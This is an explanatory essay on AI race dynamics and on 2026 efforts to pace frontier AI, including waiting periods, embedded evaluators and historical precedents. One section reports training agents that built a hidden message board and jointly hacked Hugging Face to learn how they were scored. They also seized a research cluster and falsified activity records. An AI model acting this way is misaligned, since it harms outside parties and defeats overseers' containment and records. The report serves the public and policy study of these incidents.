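If a company secretly starts racing, its rival notices only after a lag of L. By then the company has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps when the rival starts racing too. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing honestly is worth 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.345 with no lag, 0.377 with a lag of 0.25 and 0.410 with a lag of 1. The two are equal at a lag of about 0.61. With any longer lag, each company does better by cheating, so neither can count on the other to pace.

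At that point, the cheat's lead raises its profit about 36% above what it would be if the rival had kept up. When the hazard is lower, cheating becomes profitable at a shorter lag. At a hazard of 0.7, pacing can be sustained only up to a lag of about 0.20. If the hazard is at least (1 − g)α, which is 1 in this example, pacing can be sustained at any lag. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

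The longest lag, 0.61 units of time, can't sensibly be converted into months. If a discount rate of 3 stood for 10% a year, one unit would be 30 years and the lag would be about 18 years, which is absurd for AI. Only the pattern carries over to real companies. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company, could help by telling rivals about the company's models before their release.

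The assumption that an undeployed model is harmless is doubtful, because AI agents working inside a company could cause damage before any customer uses them. Secret racing would then be more dangerous for everyone than in the example, although the danger would also give a rival some reason to hesitate before cheating.

### When information helps

In *Racing to the precipice*, more information makes disaster more likely, while in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it makes restraint easier. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are just before they make one final choice, so they mainly learn how much safety they need to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn how their rivals are behaving while they can still change their own behaviour, so a company has little to gain from cheating if it expects its rivals to respond quickly.

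Better monitoring can still backfire. In their earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that the rival learns of it after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both companies may race forever, which makes a disaster certain. With a shorter delay, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, but each company would prefer to stop only after it has proof that the other has stopped.

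In the next case, each company suspects that its rival might be reckless and never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the companies may either stop at once or race to disaster. Somewhat better monitoring can then make things worse, because companies lose less by waiting for proof and so are less willing to stop first. Only much faster monitoring restores the early stop.

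Companies could also share what they discover. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace they would choose together, because no company could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. Gan concedes that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

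### More companies and uneven positions

There are more than two frontier companies, which probably makes restraint harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, more goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a disaster caused by a rival would hurt a company just as much if it had stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win. This would explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions to build it.

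Gan's model suggests how large the effect could be. It covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they are all held to the same limit on the share of computing power they use for capability research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%. If each company must instead use 25% of its computing power for safety, with no limit on speed, the chance falls only to 54%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from an illustrative scenario, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the percentages.

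Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can credibly commit to developing more slowly, its rivals slow down too. Gan agrees that rivals slow down somewhat, but finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

Rivals also differ in strength. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. If losing control of AI would be harmful enough, both pause out of self-interest. If it would be less harmful and the states are almost level, both race. In one range between these cases, they face a stag hunt, in which each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In another range, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the weaker state races because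 it sees a chance to overtake the leader.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result from a simplified AI race, in which players who fell behind were drawn towards unsafe choices. Unsafe play earned more points in every round. Over the whole race, players who were always safe could expect 59 points each, while players who were always unsafe could expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of escaping the risk they had built up. Once the chance of losing everything rose above about 13%, they would all have done better by being safe.

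*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that only the most capable system is dangerous, so a follower that races does no harm until it overtakes the leader. If a weaker company that cuts corners can also cause a disaster, the leader's restraint protects everyone much less.

### Disagreement about the risk

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both companies know the hazard and agree on it. If one company puts it at 0.9 and the other at 0.4, the second expects 0.417 from racing and 0.400 from pacing. It will therefore race, breaking an agreement that the companies would have kept if both had put the hazard at 0.9.

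No one knows where the safety threshold is, either. In the example, pacing has a large advantage because it removes all risk. If companies that paced still faced a hazard of 0.4, pacing together would be worth 1/2.9, or 0.345, the same as racing together at a hazard of 0.9. Even a company that accepts that AI could be catastrophic therefore has little reason to pace unless it believes the extra time would considerably reduce the risk.

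### Companies that care about more than profit

The companies in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to society. A small change to the example shows how much easier. Suppose that each company counts a disaster as costing society K times the company's current profit rate, on top of its own losses. With a constant hazard λ, racing together is then worth

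(1 − λK) / (2 + λ)

At a hazard of 0.4, profit alone leads both companies to race. But if K is above 0.1, racing together is worth less than the 0.400 they would get by pacing. Each company's own future profits are worth about 0.4 on the same scale, so they only need to give the harm to everyone else a quarter of the weight they give their own losses. At a hazard of 0.9, a K of 0.04 is enough to make a leader slow down even if its rival never will.

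These thresholds are low, since an AI disaster could cost society far more than any company's profits, but both companies have to meet them. If only A cares about society and the hazard is 0.4, B still prefers to race whatever A does. Once B has caught up, A cannot reduce the risk by slowing down, because B's capability now determines it.

Concern for society can also be a reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Altman and Amodei have said a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. A team that believes its rival would misuse AI has high enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, even if it wants nothing for itself. In their model, when five teams know nothing about each other's capabilities, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 60%, whatever the teams' motives.

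## How companies and governments tried to agree on a slower pace in 2026

Rival companies can slow down together only if each has good reason to believe the others are doing the same. In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of most frontier companies said publicly that they wanted a slower pace. Six companies signed a safety pact at the White House, and one delayed a training run, but they did not agree on how fast AI may advance.

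### What an agreement needs

An agreement to slow down starts with a shared belief that speed is dangerous, because a company that thinks the risk is small would rather race. It also needs a limit that an inspector can check, such as not using a new model for research until 60 days after its training ends, because every company will claim to be careful. Inspectors need access inside the company, since outsiders see a model only when the company releases it. Cheating must also have consequences that arrive before the cheater gains a useful lead.

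Companies may also need legal permission to slow down together. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, and a joint delay of new AI models could look like such an agreement.

By December 2026, company leaders largely shared the belief, and outside evaluators had started work inside at least one company. The companies had no common limit on speed and faced no set penalty for going too fast.

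### Amodei's plan of September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a three-step plan in which companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. It promised to admit embedded evaluators from an outside organisation, such as the nonprofit METR. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models, including the methods it uses to train them.

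Such access let METR make estimates that a rival could hardly have made from Anthropic's products. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to study internal data and interview staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the change, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

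Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on how fast AI may advance unchecked. Amodei warned that parts of this would be legally difficult and would need government support. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. Getting rival states to test models before release would be harder, and setting a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

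Amodei compared that speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Missiles were easier to count than training runs, however, because satellites can photograph missile silos, while a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre from the outside.

### Who agreed, and what they did next

Musk, Hassabis and Altman endorsed a slower pace. Altman also called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, counts Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had dissented two days before the essay appeared. The American and Chinese governments did not join in.

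Admitting evaluators is a weaker commitment than accepting a speed limit, and the companies' next steps were mixed. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", as Basu reported. On 29 September, however, it launched products designed to let AI work more independently, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic began working with evaluators but went ahead with its own listing, which raised $81 billion in November. Karpf had already remarked in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers but not enough to delay the listing.

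### What governments committed to

The six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Under the accord, a company that trains frontier models should monitor their capabilities and alignment, and make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that these controls work. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

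None of this is legally binding, and Trump said AI companies should police themselves. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so a company could race ahead even if an auditor found that all its controls worked. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The regular meetings may be the most useful part, since they give rivals a place to discuss standards that a later law could enforce.

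The accord was weak because the White House preferred it that way, though the US government can do more. In June 2026 the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too, as Parekh recounts.

In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't oblige either to slow down. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. A similar delay would be far too long if AI is advancing as fast as Amodei believes.

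### The November proposals

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* contains five principles for legislation:

- Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
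- Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it.
- Regulators slow development by blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to restrain recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Models already do this in mild forms, such as writing code to filter training data. In the most extreme form, a model could build its successor, which would build the next one, with no human involved. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to do this and that no company should allow it.

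Meanwhile, Anthropic took some steps of its own. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. It also delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay, which will last longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

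The staff changes may be a bigger sacrifice for the company than the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

### Turning a waiting period into a rule

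A waiting period is enforceable only if an outsider knows when it began. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that the company send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact numbers that make up the model. Changing the model changes the hash, so the company cannot later substitute a different model undetected. Until the wait is over, the company may use the model only for safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90.

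The rule would apply to any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so a company could not avoid it by making many small improvements, which would eventually add up. The company could continue training during the wait. If it had to stop, research advances would accumulate, and it would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

Someone would still have to decide what counts as "substantially more capable". A company could also use a model it never filed, and an embedded evaluator would probably have the best chance of noticing.

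Amodei's last principle is harder to measure, because regulators would have to judge whether safety had improved enough to match a model's capabilities. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputes over such judgements. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can check a cap without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

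### How much time the measures buy

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay significantly affects Anthropic's position in the race but does much less to slow AI as a whole. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can begin the later training run with better methods.

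The waiting periods would have a larger effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated how long they would delay superintelligence. Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
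| 60 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5 months later | 126 days later |
| 90 days | about 2 months later | about 5 months later | not estimated |

Lifland gives a single range for a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the table lists its lower end under 60 days and its upper end under 90. The estimates assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that his figures are uncertain.

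Research doesn't stop during the wait, because companies can keep using the best model that has already completed its waiting period. As a simplified example, suppose that better models double the speed of research every six months. A 60-day wait would then hold a company to the speed it would otherwise have reached 60 days earlier, which is 79% of its speed without the wait. If research speed doubled every two months, the same wait would reduce it to 50%.

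| Age of the newest model allowed | Speed doubles every 6 months | Speed doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 95% | 85% |
| 60 days | 79% | 50% |
| 90 days | 71% | 35% |
| 9 months | 35% | 4% |

A waiting period therefore slows research most when AI is improving fastest. Amodei calls it a control rod, after the rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running out of control. The 9-month row corresponds to a stricter rule the AI Futures Project has discussed, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. The percentages compare speeds at a single moment. Over time, slower research would also slow the doubling, and the wait would then slow research less.

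The 126 days from a 60-day wait are about a third of a year, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. A regulator could lengthen the wait, and the other principles might add time. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he wrote that Amodei was offering to slow down to about 85. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of models remain before AI becomes critically capable. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, repeated six times, would add up to only 84 days, even if each wait stopped research completely.

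Lifland views the experiment more favourably. He thinks the 14-day wait is worthwhile, partly because it lets a company practise the technique before anyone depends on it.

### Profits and competition law

A cartel raises its members' profits by restricting what they sell, and an agreement to slow down AI could do something similar. The companies could spend less on racing, and those in front would have less reason to fear being overtaken. Amodei even presents this as an advantage, saying that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without losing their commercial position. Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned.

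Profit-seeking companies will only keep an agreement that does not ruin them, so a slowdown is not bad just because it suits them. It matters more whether the rules also protect them from new competitors and from the law. Amodei's proposals offer less protection than an established company might want. Under them, states could pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and a company that followed the rules would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

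Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day the company announced the delay. One day's trading isn't enough to tell whether investors thought the delay would cost little, thought stricter rules would help Anthropic, or were reacting to something else.

Karpf's point about enforcement is harder to answer. Amodei cited the supervisors that regulators place inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Banks listen to these supervisors because the government can punish them, but an evaluator working at a company's invitation can only report what it finds. The November proposals would give the government the power to block a release or a training run, but only if Congress passes them.

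Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. This is compatible with Amodei's warning about legal difficulties. A company that decides by itself to admit evaluators or delay its own model usually doesn't break competition law. The legal risk comes when rivals agree with one another to hold back. A compulsory waiting period would largely avoid this risk, since each company would be obeying the government rather than following an agreement with its competitors.

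### China and the limits of a lead

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Each month that the United States slowed down alone would take a month off that lead. A 126-day delay would cut a nine-month lead to about five months. The extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too.

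Amodei proposes slowing China by other means, especially by restricting its access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz notes that the November essay backs three bills for this purpose. Amodei also argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. This is plausible for a delay of a few months but less convincing for one longer than the lead over China. Export controls may also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

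Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, and that taking that long would require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

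Much of this disagreement depends on how hard alignment is. If it takes a year or two of work, a country with a lead and effective export controls might manage without an agreement. If it takes a decade, every lead that Amodei describes is far too short.

### The lives that AI could save

A slowdown would also lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Anyone who argues for delay has to explain why it would justify more deaths like his.

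About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a slowdown that postponed this by four months would result in roughly 10 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the slowdown would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.125 percentage points. A one-year delay would result in about 30 million more deaths and would need to lower that chance by more than about 0.375 points.

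These thresholds are low for anyone who thinks the danger is serious and the extra time would help. They also leave out future generations. But just as many lives are lost to a delay that does almost nothing for safety, so it matters what researchers do with the time.

The calculation also assumes that the delay ends on schedule. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that it might not. On this view, rapid progress depends on enormous investment, which depends on momentum, and a pause would frighten away investors who would be hard to bring back. If there is a 10% chance that a pause sets AI back by 30 years, the expected number of lives lost to the delay rises by 90 million, and the threshold rises from 0.125 to about 1.25 percentage points.

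The rise in Anthropic's share price suggests that investors can tolerate a short delay by one company, but it is little evidence of how they would react if the whole industry stopped. The objection is therefore much stronger against a full pause than against a waiting period during which research and sales continue.

### A fuller design

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people can slow superintelligence enough for the world to prepare, but can't prevent it forever. Under the plan, governments would slow AI research, force companies to be more open and spread power over AI across more companies and countries.

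Plan A would last for years, while Amodei's waiting period would gain a few months. Plan A also begins with international coordination, so it doesn't depend on the United States finishing the safety work before losing its lead. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. That gives negotiators something specific to bargain over, although they would still have to agree on how to measure capability.

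Spreading power across more companies and countries would make it harder for any one to dominate the rest. It could also make a race more dangerous, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that companies spend more on speed and less on safety when they have more competitors. The plan therefore depends on limits that bind every developer, including those that join later.

So far, the United States and China have got no further than a hotline and a general wish to cooperate. The AI Futures Project accepts that starting with American regulation may be better in practice, even though Plan A puts international coordination first. If China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would switch to what he calls Plan B, in which the United States develops AI as slowly as it can without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. Amodei already proposes something close to this.

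## How warnings and public opinion turn into law

A law can bind a company that refuses to join an agreement, but someone first has to persuade a government to pass it. Luke Muehlhauser (2013) asked in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* whether people could trust the world's political and business leaders to act in time. Muehlhauser was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

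Muehlhauser credits the argument that society will choose a good path mainly to the researcher Carl Shulman. According to this argument, there will probably be visible signs before dangerous AI arrives, because AI performance in fields such as speech recognition and games tends to improve smoothly. Leaders who see these signs will probably take safety measures, as they did against asteroids. Even selfish leaders have a reason to act, since a disaster would hit them too. The measures will probably work, partly because leaders can find good experts by simple cues such as Nobel prizes, and partly because early AI systems can help make later ones safe.

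Muehlhauser found little comfort in this, because leaders had handled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War badly, often despite plenty of warning. Muehlhauser also thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI would arrive without visible signals, and expected the safety measures to fall short. In *Elites and AI*, a follow-up that collected other people's opinions, Muehlhauser answered "probably not".

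The people quoted there disagreed about self-interest. Anna Salamon, a researcher at the same institute, pointed out that somebody would have profited if Germany had won the war with an atomic bomb, while nobody profits if AI kills everyone. The economist James Miller thought this could make matters worse. He imagined a racehorse with poor odds, where the world will end if it loses. A gambler should bet everything on that horse, because losing the money won't matter if the world ends.

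Visible signals have now arrived, so the first part of Shulman's argument has held up. The rest depends on whether warnings lead to enforced rules. For that to happen, an incident or an expert must raise the alarm, the public must take notice, a group must organise a demand, a legislature must pass a law and officials must enforce it. If each of these five stages succeeded 70% of the time, given that the earlier ones had, about 17% of warnings (0.7⁵) would end in an enforced rule.

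### Four earlier warnings

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but manufacturers resisted wider limits. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. The next year DuPont, the largest producer, said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and American industry began to support international limits. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join, and eventually every country did.

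In 1974, before anyone had been hurt, Paul Berg and other scientists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, because nobody knew whether the resulting microbes would be dangerous. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. The agency relaxed the rules once the experiments proved safer than feared.

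The atomic bomb was a far more vivid warning. In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear activities. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb.

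President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems whom *Elites and AI* quotes, took this as a solid basis for hope that people can give up dangerous technologies. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which provided for no inspectors, and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

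| | Visible harm | Cheap substitute | Producers | Ease of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Clear from 1985 | Yes, within a few years | A small number of companies | Fairly easy | Worldwide phase-out |
| DNA experiments | None | Safer methods and a short wait | Laboratories that mostly relied on grants | Fairly easy | Rules within two years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1946 | Extreme | None | One country, with another close behind | Hard without intrusive inspections | No agreement |
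| Biological weapons | Little | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers | A few governments | Very hard | A treaty, secretly broken |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Some | Older models, at a commercial cost | A few leading companies in rival countries | Hard from outside | Some state laws |

Ease of checking compliance fits the pattern of successes and failures better than visible harm does. Visible harm was greatest with nuclear weapons and absent from the DNA experiments, and it does not separate the two groups. Four cases are too few to prove much, and the two failures also involved military rivals, who had the most to lose by trusting each other.

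AI has few leading producers, as CFCs did, and compliance with limits on it is hard to check, as with biological weapons. The lack of a good substitute may matter just as much. People could keep using refrigerators after CFCs were phased out, but a company that holds back its best AI model withholds something its customers want.

The producers also helped make the Montreal Protocol possible by changing sides. While they were united against limits, twelve years of scientific warnings had led to little beyond the ban on spray cans.

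### Why a majority can lose to a few companies

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people often fail to organise around a popular cause. A safety law protects people who did nothing to get it passed, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. In a large group, one person's effort also makes almost no difference. A company with a lot at stake, however, may gain even by acting alone.

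Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $1 billion each and benefit 300 million people by $50 each. The public would gain $15 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion, so the rule is worth having. Suppose also that every $10 million of campaigning changes the rule's chance of passing by 5 percentage points, and that smaller sums have proportional effects. A company that spends $10 million against the rule avoids an expected loss of $50 million. A citizen who gives $20 in favour of it raises its chance of passing by one in ten million, which is worth $1,500 to the public but only a two-thousandth of a cent to the donor.

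Much higher stakes barely change the result. US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so if the rule also lowered everyone's chance of being killed by AI by one percentage point, it would be worth about $100,000 to each person. The $20 donation would then return one cent.

Olson saw some ways around this problem. An organisation can offer its members benefits that others don't get, as a trade union does when it represents them in disputes. A single member may also have so much at stake that it will pay the full cost alone. Well-meaning people also calculate differently, because someone who cares about everyone's welfare counts all $1,500 of benefit from a $20 contribution. A cause with a large, unorganised public behind it therefore depends heavily on people who will work for it at a personal loss.

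Olson's argument also suggests that people will organise politically over data centres sooner than over the danger that AI will escape human control. People who live near a data centre have a lot to lose and can easily find one another, while the danger of losing control of AI is spread over the whole world.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest warning of 2026 came from tests inside OpenAI. In May the company was training new research models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep many of them off the internet and apart from one another. They could install software through a shared service called Artifactory, and they discovered they could leave messages in it. In the first message, on 12 May, an agent asked other agents for a missing file.

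An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. But even within the company, this first warning did not reach the leaders who dealt with an Artifactory failure in early July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did not know about the message board or its significance. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and the company restarted its tests.

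The agents soon set up a new board. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a string of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files over the following days. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

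The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. They wrongly believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some noted in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but took part anyway. Agents also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the activity records the investigators examined, though only on a small scale.

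Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, The Record reported. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, the same day agents gained control of one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were behind the attack.

Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR and one for the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Their assignment excluded the earlier incidents during training, the break-in at OpenAI itself and the company's planned fixes. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators said they had noted every important removal. They admitted that some of their drafting decisions reflected a worry that companies might stop inviting outsiders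 in. An investigator who could demand access would not have that worry. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which would examine whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work.

The attack led to some changes at OpenAI. The company paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). New monitoring and other safeguards increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%. If staff cannot rule out a danger within 30 minutes of an alert, they must stop the run. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, and that an unreleased model called Astra had separately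 reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, but both events probably contributed.

Politicians also reacted quickly. By 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of the House of Representatives had unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026).

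But AI companies still could not guarantee that their agents would stay inside a test environment, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The attack had done limited damage and did not affect OpenAI's customers or kill anyone, so the public had less to see than it did with the hole in the ozone layer.

### What the public thinks, and how much it matters to voters

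Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. In February 2026, 63% of US adults told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in May, 71% said too quickly. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, reported in October that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

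These surveys used different questions and methods, so small differences between their results mean little. But the surveys show no sign that the July attack turned many people against the pace of AI. The attack mainly affected politicians and experts, who now had a concrete example of something the public already feared in general terms.

In September 2026, 73% of American adults told Quinnipiac University that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). "Somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give, and it includes people who think the danger is remote. The party split is also unusually small. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said that AI was advancing too quickly.

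Politicians respond more to the issues that decide people's votes than to the opinions people give pollsters. Voters in the November congressional elections cared most about the economy, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026). More than half called data centres a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one, according to *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026). Most Republicans did not want a data centre built near them but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, so Republican politicians could ignore that opposition without losing many votes.

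PBS reported that opposition to data centres rose from 49% early in the year to 61% in the summer. Candidates from both parties ran advertisements against them, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), and voters worried about electricity prices, water and jobs. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. We would expect this from Olson's argument, since the burdens fell on particular places and residents could vote on the matter directly.

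### Political money on both sides

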